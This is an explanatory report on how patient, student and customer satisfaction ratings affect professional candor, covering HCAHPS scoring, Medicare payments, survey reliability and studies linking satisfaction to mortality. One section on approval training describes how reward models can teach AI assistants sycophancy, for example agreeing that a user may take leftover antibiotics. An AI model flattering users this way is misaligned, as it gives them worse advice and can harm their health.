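# Satisfaction scores and professional candor: evidence from medicine, teaching and commerce, and what carries over to AI assistants

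## How ratings by patients, students and customers came to carry rewards

A satisfaction score is a number calculated from clients' ratings of a professional or an institution. Hospitals, universities and businesses collect these ratings, and many tie money or promotion to the scores. Suppose a man with a bad cough asks an urgent-care doctor for an antibiotic. She tells him she thinks he has a virus, which antibiotics don't treat, and advises him to rest. The next day a survey firm working for the clinic texts him a link, and he rates her from one to five. The doctor knew when she refused him that the clinic bases part of her bonus on her average rating for the year.

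Critics of patient satisfaction scores argue that tying money to ratings rewards professionals for pleasing clients at the expense of candor, meaning telling clients what is true and relevant to their interests, including refusals, bad news and low marks. Defenders answer that clients notice real failings, such as a doctor who never explained a refusal, and that institutions won't find out about them without asking. Universities and businesses have much the same debate, which has recently spread to AI assistants, since companies train them partly on what people approve of.

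### The patient surveys

Patient surveys developed as a private business. In 1985 two Notre Dame professors, the medical anthropologist Irwin Press and the sociologist and statistician Rod Ganey, founded Press Ganey to design and run surveys for hospitals. They essentially created the market, according to *History of Medicine* (2013), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal. More than 41,000 healthcare facilities, including most US hospitals, now use the systems of the company's successor, Press Ganey Forsta, according to TechEDT's *Qualtrics completes US$6.75 billion Press Ganey Forsta acquisition*. Qualtrics, a survey-software company, completed its purchase in May 2026.

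The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) launched its survey program in October 1995 to address problems with the satisfaction surveys that many organizations were already giving patients. The questions differed from sponsor to sponsor and often changed from year to year, and the answers gave no usable information about what had happened during care, according to AHRQ's *The CAHPS Program*. CAHPS (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) began with health plans and now offers free, standardized surveys for many settings, including doctors' offices.

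The family's hospital survey is HCAHPS, pronounced "H-caps". In 2002 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older Americans, announced that it would develop a survey of hospital patients. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Press Ganey and HCAHPS*, Press Ganey's chief executive, Mel Hall, was concerned that the administration seemed largely unaware that a market in such surveys existed. CMS put the survey into use in October 2006 and published the first results in March 2008. The private firms survived, and hospitals may hire an approved vendor to run HCAHPS. Hospitals may also add up to 12 questions of their own, which CMS does not review or see.

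The current version has 32 questions, 22 of them about the care itself, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024). Hospitals or their vendors send it to a random sample of adult inpatients, whether or not they have Medicare, between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge. The text message sent to the man with the cough was not an HCAHPS survey, because it arrived the next day and he had never been an inpatient. CMS posts each hospital's results on a public comparison website, updates them four times a year, and gives a star rating to hospitals with at least 100 completed surveys.

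### Satisfaction and experience

AHRQ says its surveys measure patient experience, not satisfaction. Its *What Is Patient Experience?* defines satisfaction as whether care met a patient's expectations, and experience as whether something happened, or how often. In the three HCAHPS questions about doctors, patients report how often their doctors treated them with respect, listened to them, and explained things in language they could understand (Bryant, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of Early Admission Surveys on Physicians' Communication Skills*). Patients choose from "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "always", and only "always" counts toward the score.

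The wording of the survey question matters. If asked whether he was satisfied, the man with the cough may well say no, because he came for an antibiotic and left without one. If asked how often the doctor explained things clearly, he can answer "always" while still being annoyed. If patients do separate their satisfaction from their rating of the doctor's explanations, a doctor can refuse an antibiotic without penalty, and much of the critics' case does not apply to surveys of this kind.

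The distinction between experience and satisfaction is less clear than AHRQ's account suggests. Whether a doctor was respectful is still a judgment, and an annoyed patient may judge less generously. HCAHPS also asks patients for an overall rating of the hospital and whether they would recommend it, and both questions closely resemble satisfaction questions. Employers often blur the distinction too, and researchers who study doctors' pay tend to find "satisfaction" and "experience" in the same line of the contract. None of the three questions about doctors measures whether what the doctor told the patient was correct, which most patients could not judge anyway.

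### From scores to money

At first, hospitals could lose 2.0 percentage points from their annual Medicare payment increase if they failed to publish the required measures, including HCAHPS, according to an older CMS page titled *HCAHPS*. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then made the scores themselves count toward payment, starting with patients discharged in October 2012.

Medicare holds back 2 percent of each participating hospital's base payments for inpatient stays, about $1.9 billion for fiscal year 2027 according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a digest of the payment rules by a professional body for healthcare finance. CMS gives each hospital a combined performance score and pays out the whole pool in proportion to the scores, so a hospital may get back more or less than it gave up. The HCAHPS survey makes up a quarter of the score, and the rest comes from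 deaths and complications, safety measures such as infection rates, and cost. For 2027, six parts of the survey count, including communication with doctors and the overall rating.

If the pool is divided by weight, patients' answers determine roughly half a percent of a hospital's base Medicare payments, or about $475 million a year nationally. A single hospital's stake can be larger or smaller because its payout depends on how all the others score. HFMA reports estimates that 51.7 percent of 2,448 hospitals will gain from the program as a whole and that the average net change is 0.132 percent. The money is worth pursuing for a hospital on a thin margin, but it is a small part of revenue.

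Whether this pressure reaches an individual doctor depends on her employer. Incentives tied to patient satisfaction are older than the federal program. *A Review and Characterization of the Various Perceptions of Quality Cancer Care* describes a survey of 348 California cancer specialists in 2000, in which 20 percent had incentives based on patient satisfaction surveys. In a national sample of 3,234 physicians in 2008, the figure was 21 percent, according to *Physician Financial Incentives and Care for the Underserved in the United States*. The insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts also included patient experience targets in a contract it developed in 2007, according to *Using Patient‐Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice*. By 2013, the pay of most senior healthcare executives depended partly on patient satisfaction scores, according to *History of Medicine*.

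For *Physician Compensation Arrangements and Financial Performance Incentives in US Health Systems* (2022), Reid, Tom and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 31 physician organizations in four states between 2017 and 2019 and checked their answers against the pay documents. About half of the organizations rewarded patient satisfaction or experience. Where they did, it made up on average 2.8 percent of a primary care doctor's pay and 2.1 percent of a specialist's. Where volume, meaning the number of services a doctor performs, counted toward pay, it made up 68 percent for primary care doctors and 74 percent for specialists. The researchers chose the organizations deliberately, partly because their states published performance data, so the share that rewarded satisfaction may be different nationally. The finding about the size of the incentive is probably more reliable.

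Two or three percent of pay is a weak reason to write a bad prescription. A doctor whose pay depends on volume also has a reason to please her patients even if nobody surveys them, because she wants them to come back. Critics who find doctors giving in to patients therefore have to show that the survey, rather than the much larger volume incentive, was responsible.

Doctors' pay may also be becoming less tied to satisfaction scores. *In physician bonuses, this key factor is on the wane* (Garvey, 2025) reports that, among one large recruiting firm's job searches, the share of bonus offers that included any quality measure fell from 64 percent in 2019–2020 to 16 percent in 2024–2025. Quality covers more than satisfaction, but an executive at the firm told Garvey that satisfaction scores are usually a big part of it, and gave the example of a patient who leaves a bad review after a doctor refuses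 pain medication. These are offers to new hires from one firm's clients, so they are weak evidence about contracts already in force. The American Medical Association's policy is that satisfaction surveys should play only a supporting part in deciding what doctors earn.

Ratings can affect doctors' jobs as well as their pay. *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) analyzed a state medical society's 2012 survey of its members about the scores. Of the 131 doctors who answered these questions, 59 percent said that part of their compensation depended on the ratings, and 26 doctors, or 20 percent, said that an employer had threatened their job over them. Only 3.9 percent of the society's estimated 4,000 members took part, and more than half of those who did worked in emergency departments. Doctors with a grievance also had the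 most reason to answer, so the survey shows that such threats happen, but not how often. Of these doctors, 63 percent did not know their own average score, which complicates the critics' case.

### Students and customers

Student evaluations, the end-of-course questionnaires in which students rate the teacher and the course, are older than any hospital survey. The psychologist Herman Remmers was publishing research on a rating scale for instructors at Purdue University in the 1920s. Universities use the results to help teachers improve, but committees also consider them when deciding on promotion, tenure or contract renewal. For a lecturer on a short contract, the evaluations may be most of what the committee knows about her teaching. Unlike a doctor, she also grades the people who rate her, so she could offer higher grades in return for good ratings.

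In commerce, ratings often bring rewards or penalties without a committee deciding. Online marketplaces show a seller's average rating beside the goods and may use it to rank search results. Ride-hailing companies can drop drivers whose average falls below a minimum. This raises few worries about candor for a parcel delivery or taxi ride, because customers can see for themselves whether they got what they paid for. Candor becomes a concern when customers are paying for someone's judgment, such as a financial adviser's recommendations or a mechanic's opinion on whether a car will pass inspection.

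### The chain the critics need

To get from "institutions reward ratings" to "clients suffer for it", the critics need four claims to hold in a row:

1. Clients rate professionals higher for being pleased than for being well served.
2. The rating affects the professional's pay or career.
3. Professionals change what they say or do because of it.
4. Clients end up worse off.

Few studies test more than one or two of these links, and a strong result on one is easy to mistake for a result on the whole chain. Link 1 requires that happy clients give high marks. It also requires that what pleases clients differs from what is good for them, as it did for the man with the cough, often enough to change an average.

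One small dataset shows how hard that is to establish. Berkovich's *The Unintended Consequences of Linking Patient Satisfaction Scores to Physician Pay* reports that doctors at a health system's outpatient practices in suburban Philadelphia had higher satisfaction scores if they prescribed more narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. Link 1 predicts this. But patients also shop around for a doctor who suits them, as Berkovich points out, and those who want stimulants may end up with doctors who prescribe them. In the same data, early-career women scored 10.2 percentage points below early-career men, which suggests that ratings can depend on who the doctor is as well as on what she does.

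Link 3 can be benign. At a Florida hospital, Bryant and colleagues asked 41 patients the three HCAHPS questions about doctors a day or two after admission, and alerted the medical team whenever a patient gave less than a perfect answer. The doctors carried a card of techniques: knock, sit down, smile when appropriate, avoid jargon, and explain a test before ordering it. The number of patients giving perfect answers rose from 18 to 34 by discharge. There was no comparison group, and patients about to go home may rate everyone more kindly, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the hospital was coaching its doctors to do better on a survey that affects its payments, and it mostly taught them manners, plus some explaining that would, if anything, make them more candid. Whether the same pressure also distorts prescriptions or grades is a separate question. Link 4 needs a further step, because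 clients could lose a little candor and still benefit overall from better explanations.

### Approval training and sycophancy

In this report, an assistant is a conversational AI system built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text gives poor advice, so developers train it further. In the standard method, they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to estimate, as a number, how much people would like a given answer to a question. The assistant then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Developers can also use reactions from ordinary use, such as clicks on a thumbs-up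 button. This report calls any user reaction used in training in this way, whether a click or a choice between two answers, an approval signal.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Suppose the man with the cough tells an assistant he is sure he needs an antibiotic and asks whether last year's leftover pills will do. The assistant could go along with him, or it could tell him that the cause is probably a virus and that he should leave the pills alone. If the people comparing such answers even slightly prefer the agreeable one, the reward model learns that preference, and training can carry it into conversations with millions of other users without anyone intending it. The doctor at the clinic could consider her bonus and refuse anyway, but ratings act directly on how an assistant answers,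 so links 2 and 3 become a single step.

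## Top-box scores, percentile ranks and chance

Clinics put patients' survey answers through several calculations before setting a doctor's bonus, and these calculations affect how much money the doctor could lose by refusing one patient's request. Medicare's calculations are the easiest to follow because CMS publishes its rules. Private scorecards for individual doctors use some of the same steps, usually with far fewer surveys.

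### From patients' answers to hospital payments

CMS first reduces the answers to a top-box score, the percentage of respondents who chose the most favorable answer. All other answers count as zero. Bryant and colleagues explain that the top answer is "always" for the questions about doctors and a 9 or 10 for the overall rating, on a scale of 0 to 10. A hospital where 78 percent of the answers about doctors are "always" has a top-box score of 78 percent for those questions.

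CMS then makes two corrections. It adjusts for how the hospital ran the survey, because patients answer more generously by phone than by mail. It also adjusts for the kinds of patients the hospital treats, which researchers call case-mix adjustment and CMS calls patient-mix adjustment. CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁)

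Here y is the score after the correction for survey method. Each h is the hospital's average on one patient characteristic, m is the national average on the same characteristic, and a is the number of points CMS adds per unit of difference. CMS estimates the a's by measuring, in national data, how much more or less generously each kind of patient answers.

For example, patients rate their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), and each step toward "poor" makes an "always" about doctors 3.23 points less likely. If the hospital's patients average half a step worse than the national figure of 2.96, CMS adds 1.6 points. Patients who planned their stay give ratings about 7 points higher. If 10 percent of this hospital's patients planned theirs, against 20 percent nationally, CMS adds another 0.7. If its patients are otherwise typical, the hospital's score rises from 78 to 80.3.

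Some of the differences between patients are much larger. Other things being equal, patients who speak Spanish at home are 13 points more likely than English speakers to give a hospital a 9 or 10. Among medical patients, people aged 18 to 24 are 16 points less likely to do so than people over 85. Differences between hospitals' raw scores would therefore partly reflect their patients' ages and languages.

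The formula also covers education, mental health, the type of care, and how quickly the patient answered the survey. It has no term for whether a doctor refused a patient's request. CMS has a reason to leave out refusals, because the adjustment is for differences among patients and a refusal is something the hospital does. But patients also differ in what they ask for. A hospital where many people ask for opioids will refuse more often than one where few do, and if refusals lower ratings, CMS will not correct for it.

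A percentile rank is the share of comparable providers that score lower. In CMS's *HCAHPS Percentiles* (2026), which covers 3,949 hospitals, the median score for communication with doctors is 79. A quarter of hospitals score 76 or below and a quarter score 83 or above. Because half the hospitals score within this seven-point range, a one-point change near the median moves a hospital six to eight percentiles. The example hospital, at 80.3, would rank in the high 50s.

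For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, Medicare bases payment on how scores from patients discharged in 2025 compare with standards set from 2023 data, not on hospitals' current rank. The Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) gives a threshold of 77.53 and a benchmark of 86.29 for communication with doctors. The threshold is the median hospital's score in 2023, and the benchmark is the average score of the top tenth. A hospital earns no points below the threshold, 1 to 9 from the threshold up to the benchmark, and 10 at the benchmark or above (Gugliuzza, 2025, *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview*). The example hospital's adjusted score of 80.3 earns about 3 points, while its unadjusted 78 would have earned about 1.

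A hospital can also earn up to 9 points for improving on its own 2023 score, and CMS counts whichever figure is higher. The six parts of the survey that count toward payment carry equal weight through fiscal year 2029, according to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024). CMS totals the points and awards up to 20 more for consistency, based on the hospital's weakest part, according to a CMS guide (2018) written when eight parts counted. This gives administrators an extra reason to raise their lowest score. Still, communication with doctors, one of the six parts, determines less than a tenth of a percent of a hospital's base Medicare payments.

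### What top-box scoring does to the incentive

Top-box scoring counts only the highest ratings, so it registers some drops in satisfaction and misses others. Suppose twenty patients rate a hospital from 0 to 10, and the top-box score is the percentage who choose 9 or 10. If one patient's rating falls from 9 to 8, the score drops by five percentage points, but if it falls from 8 to 0, the score doesn't change.

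| One patient's rating moves from | The average rating falls by | The top-box score falls by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 8 | 0.05 | 5 points |
| 6 to 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.4 | 5 points |

Under top-box scoring, a doctor has the most to lose with patients whose ratings barely reach the top box. If she tells a contented man that his drinking is damaging his liver and his 9 becomes an 8, her score falls as much as if she had insulted him. Being blunt with a patient who was going to give a 6 anyway doesn't lower her score. This is a strange incentive, since much honest advice disappoints people only slightly.

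An average has the opposite weakness, because one furious client can lower it a lot. *Improving Student Evaluations*, a post about university teaching on the blog Bet On It, considers a class of 20 rating a professor from 1 to 5. One student who switches from 5 to 1 lowers the mean by 0.2. The typical professor averages about 4.4, so three such students can turn a fairly good evaluation into a rather bad one. The post argues that a professor who wanted to maximize his evaluations would give in to every student who came to his office to complain, but it has no data on whether professors do this. Under top-box scoring, the furious student would lower the score by 5 percentage points, the same as a student who slipped from 5 to 4.

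Whether top-box scoring or averaging penalizes candor more therefore depends on how clients react to it. Top-box scoring penalizes honest advice more if the advice mostly causes mild disappointment, while averaging penalizes it more if it enrages a few clients, as refusing a drug or failing a student may.

CMS already calculates both kinds of score. Its hospital star ratings use every answer, scored in even steps and converted to a 0-to-100 scale, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2026). Its payment program uses top-box scores. CMS explains in a filing that its testing found these scores the most useful to consumers comparing hospitals. That is a good reason to publish them, but it has little bearing on whether to base payments on them.

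### A doctor with thirty surveys

Chance matters much more for a single doctor than for a hospital. Imagine a doctor whose true top-box rate is 80 percent, meaning that 80 percent of her patients would choose the top answer if all of them replied. Thirty reply. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 points.

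Suppose that true rates among her colleagues average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of the doctors fall between 75 and 85. She is exactly average. If she is lucky by one standard error, she scores 87, and about one doctor in six is at least that lucky. A doctor whose true rate was 87 would be better than about 93 percent of her colleagues. Her printed rank would be lower, around the 80th percentile, because luck scatters her colleagues' scores too. With equally bad luck, she would land around the 20th percentile, even though she had treated her patients the same way.

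Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between providers. Here the real variance is 5² = 25 and the variance from chance is 7.3² = 53, so reliability is 25 / (25 + 53), or 0.32. About two-thirds of the variation in these doctors' scores is due to chance. If a doctor scored 87, the best guess for her true rate is about 82, because only about a third of her 7-point lead over the average is expected to be real.

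The variance due to chance is inversely proportional to the number of surveys. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum reliability for comparing people. Reaching it here takes about 150 surveys per doctor, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 600.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed spread of doctors' true rates. If the standard deviation were 10 points, 30 surveys per doctor would give a reliability of 0.65, and fewer than 40 would be enough to reach 0.7. If it were 3 points, reaching 0.7 would take more than 400. Anyone defending a bonus based on 30 surveys needs to show that the doctors' true rates differ widely.

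*Are Press Ganey Statistics Reliable?*, an article in the trade magazine EP Monthly, cites specialists who doubted Press Ganey's position that 30 to 50 responses give sound data. It reports that one emergency department received only 8 to 10 responses a month but still got a monthly analysis, which ranked it in the 1st percentile one month and the 99th two months later. The magazine's readers are emergency physicians with a stake in the matter, and the department was presumably chosen because its swing was so striking. But with nine surveys and a true rate of 80 percent, the standard error is 13 points, so swings of this kind are expected. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) notes that doctors with few respondents tend to get the highest or the lowest scores. A clinic's best- and worst-rated doctors may therefore be largely those with the fewest surveys.

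Doctors still have an incentive to please patients even though chance affects their scores. With 30 surveys, each patient who slips from the top answer lowers the score by 3.3 points. But chance makes it hard for a doctor to learn how much her candor lowers her score. If her refusals lose her two top answers out of thirty, her score falls by about 7 points, which is no more than it might change by chance. After a bad quarter she might blame refusals that had no effect, and after a good one she might not notice a real penalty.

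### Scores crowded near the top

Ranks become even more sensitive to small differences in score when nearly everyone scores well, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Press Ganey asks patients to rate doctors from "very poor" to "very good" and converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. In one example from Washington University Faculty Practice Plan's *Press Ganey Provider Scorecard Information* (2022), a doctor needs a mean of about 90 to rank above the 50th percentile. A contributor to The Rheumatologist reports that his division scored nearly 90 in one quarter and ranked below the 50th percentile. In another quarter it scored two or three points higher, at 92, and ranked 44 percentiles higher, at the 92nd.

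McIntosh, Markopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters*, analyzed the Press Ganey answers of 378 new patients of 15 ear, nose and throat doctors at a Chicago health system. However they grouped the patients, the average on every question was between about 93 and 98. Patients of the same gender as their doctor gave the doctor an average overall score of 97.8, compared with 95.0 from the other patients. Scores this high and close together make it hard to tell doctors apart, and a gap of 2.8 points can change a doctor's rank a lot.

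It is less clear that matching genders caused the gap. Thirteen of the 15 doctors were men, and only 32 of the surveys were about the two women. Most of the mismatched pairs must have been women seeing male doctors, and most of the matched pairs men seeing male doctors, so the result could mean that these women rated their doctors a little lower than the men did. In either case, a doctor's score would depend partly on which patients the doctor saw, and a mean or percentile rank doesn't correct for that unless someone adjusts the scores first.

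Bet On It proposes extending the scale with a 6 for the best professor a student has had that year and a 7 for the best ever. This might spread the scores out, although according to the post, students would probably overuse the new options. It would not reduce the problem of small samples.

### Who answers

Surveys also underrepresent some groups of patients. The Chicago health system sent its surveys by text or email, so patients with neither on file never received one. In the study, 68 percent of respondents were White and 16 percent were Black. A 2018 report found that 53 percent of patients at the institution's outpatient specialty clinics were non-Hispanic White and 25 percent were non-Hispanic Black. McIntosh and colleagues also cite an orthopedic surgery department where only 13.5 percent of patients responded, and nonrespondents were more likely to be Black.

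A low response rate biases a score only when the patients who don't reply would have answered differently from those who do, and it makes comparisons unfair when this happens more to some doctors than to others. In CMS's data, patients who take longer to answer give lower ratings, and each additional percentile of delay makes an "always" about doctors 0.19 points less likely. If patients who never reply resemble those who reply late, hospital scores are a little too high. CMS adjusts for response speed partly for this reason.

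None of this shows whether patients who were refused something are more likely to fill in the survey than patients who got what they wanted. If they are, a candid doctor's score will fall further than her patients' opinions justify. A clinic could check by comparing response rates after refusals with those after other visits.

### Why hospital scores are steadier

The defenders' case is strongest for hospitals. HCAHPS samples patients at random and adjusts the scores, and a hospital can collect hundreds of surveys a year. Under the same assumptions as in the doctor example, a hospital with 400 surveys has a standard error of 2 points and a reliability of 0.86. With 1,000 surveys, reliability rises to 0.94. The seven-point range that holds the middle half of hospitals then mostly reflects real differences between them, but this doesn't establish whether higher-scoring hospitals also give better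 care. CMS also averages three questions about doctors, which makes the result somewhat steadier than a score based on one yes-or-no question.

The defense is weaker for small hospitals. CMS publishes scores based on as few as 25 completed surveys, and at that size the same assumptions give a reliability of 0.28, slightly worse than the doctor's. Payment requires at least 100 surveys, which raises the reliability to 0.61. The standard error is then 4 points, nearly half the distance between the threshold and the benchmark, so a hospital could gain or lose several points of its payment score by chance.

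A large hospital's steadier score also gives its managers a clearer incentive. If a stricter policy on prescribing opioids lowers the score by several points, they have a fair chance of tracing the drop to the policy. A doctor with thirty surveys could hardly do that. Pressure to please patients may therefore reach doctors more often through hospital policy than through their own scores.

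## Following patients over time: satisfaction, spending and death

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) examined whether satisfied patients end up worse off. They took one year's survey answers from a national sample of American adults and tracked their medical bills, hospital stays and deaths afterwards. The most satisfied patients had higher bills than the least satisfied and a 26 percent higher risk of dying.

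### The 2012 study

Fenton and colleagues used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, in which interviewers question a nationally representative sample of Americans several times over two years about their health and medical care. Their study included 51,946 adults who took part between 2000 and 2007 and had seen a doctor at least once in the past year. They measured satisfaction in each person's first year, and spending and hospital use in the second. For the 36,428 people who joined by 2005, they also searched national death records through 2006. Follow-up averaged 3.9 years, and 1,396 people died.

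The satisfaction scale combined five questions from the CAHPS survey for health plans. Three closely resembled the HCAHPS questions about doctors, on respect, listening and clear explanations, but covered every provider seen in the past year. A fourth asked how often providers had spent enough time with the patient, and the fifth asked for an overall rating of care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the answers with equal weight and split the sample by average score into four groups of roughly equal size. They call the result satisfaction, but four of the five questions measure what AHRQ calls patient experience, so the finding, if sound, is a problem for both kinds of survey.

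The most and least satisfied patients differed in many other ways. The most satisfied were six years older on average, yet 28 percent of them rated their health as excellent, against 16 percent of the least satisfied. Fenton and colleagues therefore used statistical models to compare people who were alike in age, sex, race, income, education, region, insurance, smoking and whether they had a regular source of care. The models also adjusted for self-rated health, how many of eight chronic diseases each person had, and their spending, visits and prescriptions in the first year.

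| Second-year outcome | Least satisfied quarter | Most satisfied quarter | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency visit | 17.6% | 14.3% | odds 8% lower |
| Any hospital admission | 10.7% | 11.5% | odds 12% higher |
| Total spending | $4,646 | $4,729 | 8.8% higher |
| Prescription drug spending | $1,005 | $1,142 | 9.1% higher |

Before adjustment, the gap in total spending is only $83, or about 2 percent. It grows to 8.8 percent after adjustment, probably in large part because the satisfied patients reported better health and healthy people usually cost less to treat. The result for emergency visits narrowly missed statistical significance.

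The study compares deaths using a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another, counting at each moment only those still alive. The ratio for the most satisfied quarter of patients against the least satisfied was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). At any point during the follow-up, then, a patient in the most satisfied quarter was about 26 percent more likely to die than one in the least satisfied quarter who was similar in all the respects the model included. The Daily Herald reported this as 126 deaths for every 100, which is roughly right if the two groups are the same size and otherwise alike. The absolute difference is small. If 3.5 of every 100 patients in the least satisfied quarter died during the follow-up, about 4.4 of every 100 in the most satisfied quarter would have.

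The two middle quarters had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, so their risk of death was not clearly different from that of the least satisfied group. The excess deaths were therefore concentrated among the most satisfied patients, and risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction.

### Could unnecessary care explain the deaths?

Fenton and colleagues suggest that the cause may be low-value care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no clinical benefit. Patients often ask for such care, doctors often agree, and patients who get what they asked for tend to be more satisfied. But unnecessary care can do harm. For example, an unneeded scan may turn up a harmless abnormality and lead to risky surgery. The researchers cite earlier work on Medicare patients with chronic illnesses, in which regions that treated similar patients more intensively had higher death rates and no better quality of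 care. They also wonder whether satisfied patients have more elective admissions, since these patients were admitted more often despite making fewer emergency visits.

The effect seems too large for this to be the full explanation. After adjustment, about one more person in 100 was admitted to the hospital in a year among the most satisfied patients than among the least satisfied. The excess deaths were roughly 0.9 per 100 over 3.9 years, or 0.23 per 100 a year. If extra admissions caused all of them, about one in four of the extra patients admitted would have had to die as a result. At the bottom of the confidence interval, a hazard ratio of 1.05, the figure would be about one in 20, which is much easier to believe. This is only a rough check, because drugs and outpatient procedures could also account for some deaths.

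Brenda Sirovich, a Veterans Affairs researcher who wrote a commentary published with the study, raised the same concern. In a passage quoted in a MetaFilter post, *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, she pointed out that the effect on deaths was far larger than the effect on more immediate outcomes such as hospital admissions. A more direct test is whether patients who receive more low-value care give higher ratings. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, which measured ratings and low-value care in separate samples, found no meaningful link.

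The extra spending may have a harmless explanation. Hung (2015), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, used the same national survey but reversed the order, comparing first-year spending with second-year ratings among 10,157 adults. The highest spenders' odds of being satisfied were about three times those of the lowest spenders. Some people may like medical care, use a lot of it and rate it well. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and adjusting for first-year spending only partly accounts for it.

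They also acknowledge that they had only one year of ratings for each person, that unmeasured factors could have produced the results, and that doctors can satisfy patients without granting their requests. They ask readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

### The illness objection

The main objection is confounding by illness, in which being sick affects both a patient's ratings and her outcome, creating a misleading link between them. For example, a woman with advanced cancer might see her oncologist every two weeks, for half an hour each time, and have each scan explained to her. She might answer "always" to every question about her doctors and die the following year. The cancer would have led to both her doctor's attention and her death. A few dozen patients like her could noticeably raise the death rate in the most satisfied quarter. Sirovich similarly suggested that people with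 a strong attachment to the health system may be frailer than they look.

The authors gave two reasons to doubt that hidden illness explained the association. The most satisfied patients were healthier on average, physically and mentally. And when the researchers excluded people who rated their health as poor and people with three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.44. (The paper's wording could mean that they excluded only people with both problems, but they removed about 16 percent of the sample, and only about 4 percent rated their health as poor.) If hidden illness caused the association, removing the sickest patients should have weakened it.

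That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The confidence interval around 1.44 is 1.10 to 1.88, which overlaps heavily with the original one, so the rise could easily be chance. The averages are weak evidence about the few people who died, since a group can be healthier overall and still include more people with a fatal disease. The eight chronic diseases also left out cancer, so a patient with a newly discovered tumor who felt well could remain in the analysis after every exclusion.

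It is possible to work out how much hidden illness it would take. Suppose some condition that the models miss makes a person ten times as likely to die during the follow-up. If 2 percent of the least satisfied patients had it, about 5.4 percent of the most satisfied would need to have it to produce a hazard ratio of 1.26:

(1 + 0.054 × 9) / (1 + 0.02 × 9) = 1.26

Hidden illness would have to be that unevenly split to explain the whole result, which is a large imbalance between groups that the models have already matched on so much. But a split of 2.7 percent against 2 percent would be enough to lower the bottom of the confidence interval to 1.00, where chance becomes a plausible explanation.

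One way to reduce the problem is to compare patients with the same serious disease. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* describes a study of lung cancer patients in which better experiences with specialists were associated with lower mortality among White, Hispanic and Asian patients, the reverse of the 2012 result. Confounding can produce this pattern too, since patients whose treatment is going well have reason to think highly of their specialist.

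### The larger re-analysis

Several members of the original team returned to the question with more data. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) used the same survey and the same five questions for 92,952 adults between 2000 and 2015. Household members or other contacts reported 907 deaths during the participants' two years in the survey. The team ran three models, each adding to the one before.

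| What the model adjusts for | Odds ratio for death, most vs. least satisfied quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, education, income, region, insurance | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| The above, plus self-rated health and scores for physical and mental health | 1.57 | 1.25 to 1.98 |
| The above, plus smoking, chronic diseases, spending and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26 to 2.02 |

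An odds ratio compares the odds of dying in the two groups, and because only about 1 percent of people died, it is almost the same as a ratio of risks. In the second and third models, the odds of dying also rose steadily from the least satisfied quarter to the most satisfied, which they had not done in 2012.

In the first row, very satisfied people died no more often than very dissatisfied people of the same age, income and so on. The association between satisfaction and death appeared only when the researchers compared people in similar health. Healthier people tend to give higher ratings and die less often, which had hidden it. Accounting for more illness in the third model did not shrink the association, and Jerant and colleagues take both results as evidence against the illness objection. A further model that included cancer gave much the same result, but it recorded only whether a person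 had ever had a cancer diagnosis, so a tumor cured long ago counted the same as a terminal one.

Differences in how generously people rate things could also explain the jump between the first two models, because the second model relies on people's ratings of their own health. If two women both call their health "good" and one rates everything generously, the generous rater's true health is probably worse, and she is also more likely to give her doctors top marks. Among people with the same self-rated health, the most satisfied group would then include more people who are sicker than they say. This would produce an association at the same step where this one appeared. The explanation is conjecture, though, and the third model counts against it somewhat, because hospital stays and medical bills depend less on a person's cheerfulness and adding them changed nothing.

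Jerant and colleagues also respond to a version of the illness objection that they trace to *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014). In this version, doctors give patients more attention as they near death, and the patients' ratings rise. Jerant and colleagues reply that very satisfied patients reported better health, even after the researchers excluded everyone who died. This is weak evidence, because only 1 percent of the sample died, and removing those 907 people could hardly have changed the averages. It doesn't show whether doctors had been unusually attentive to them.

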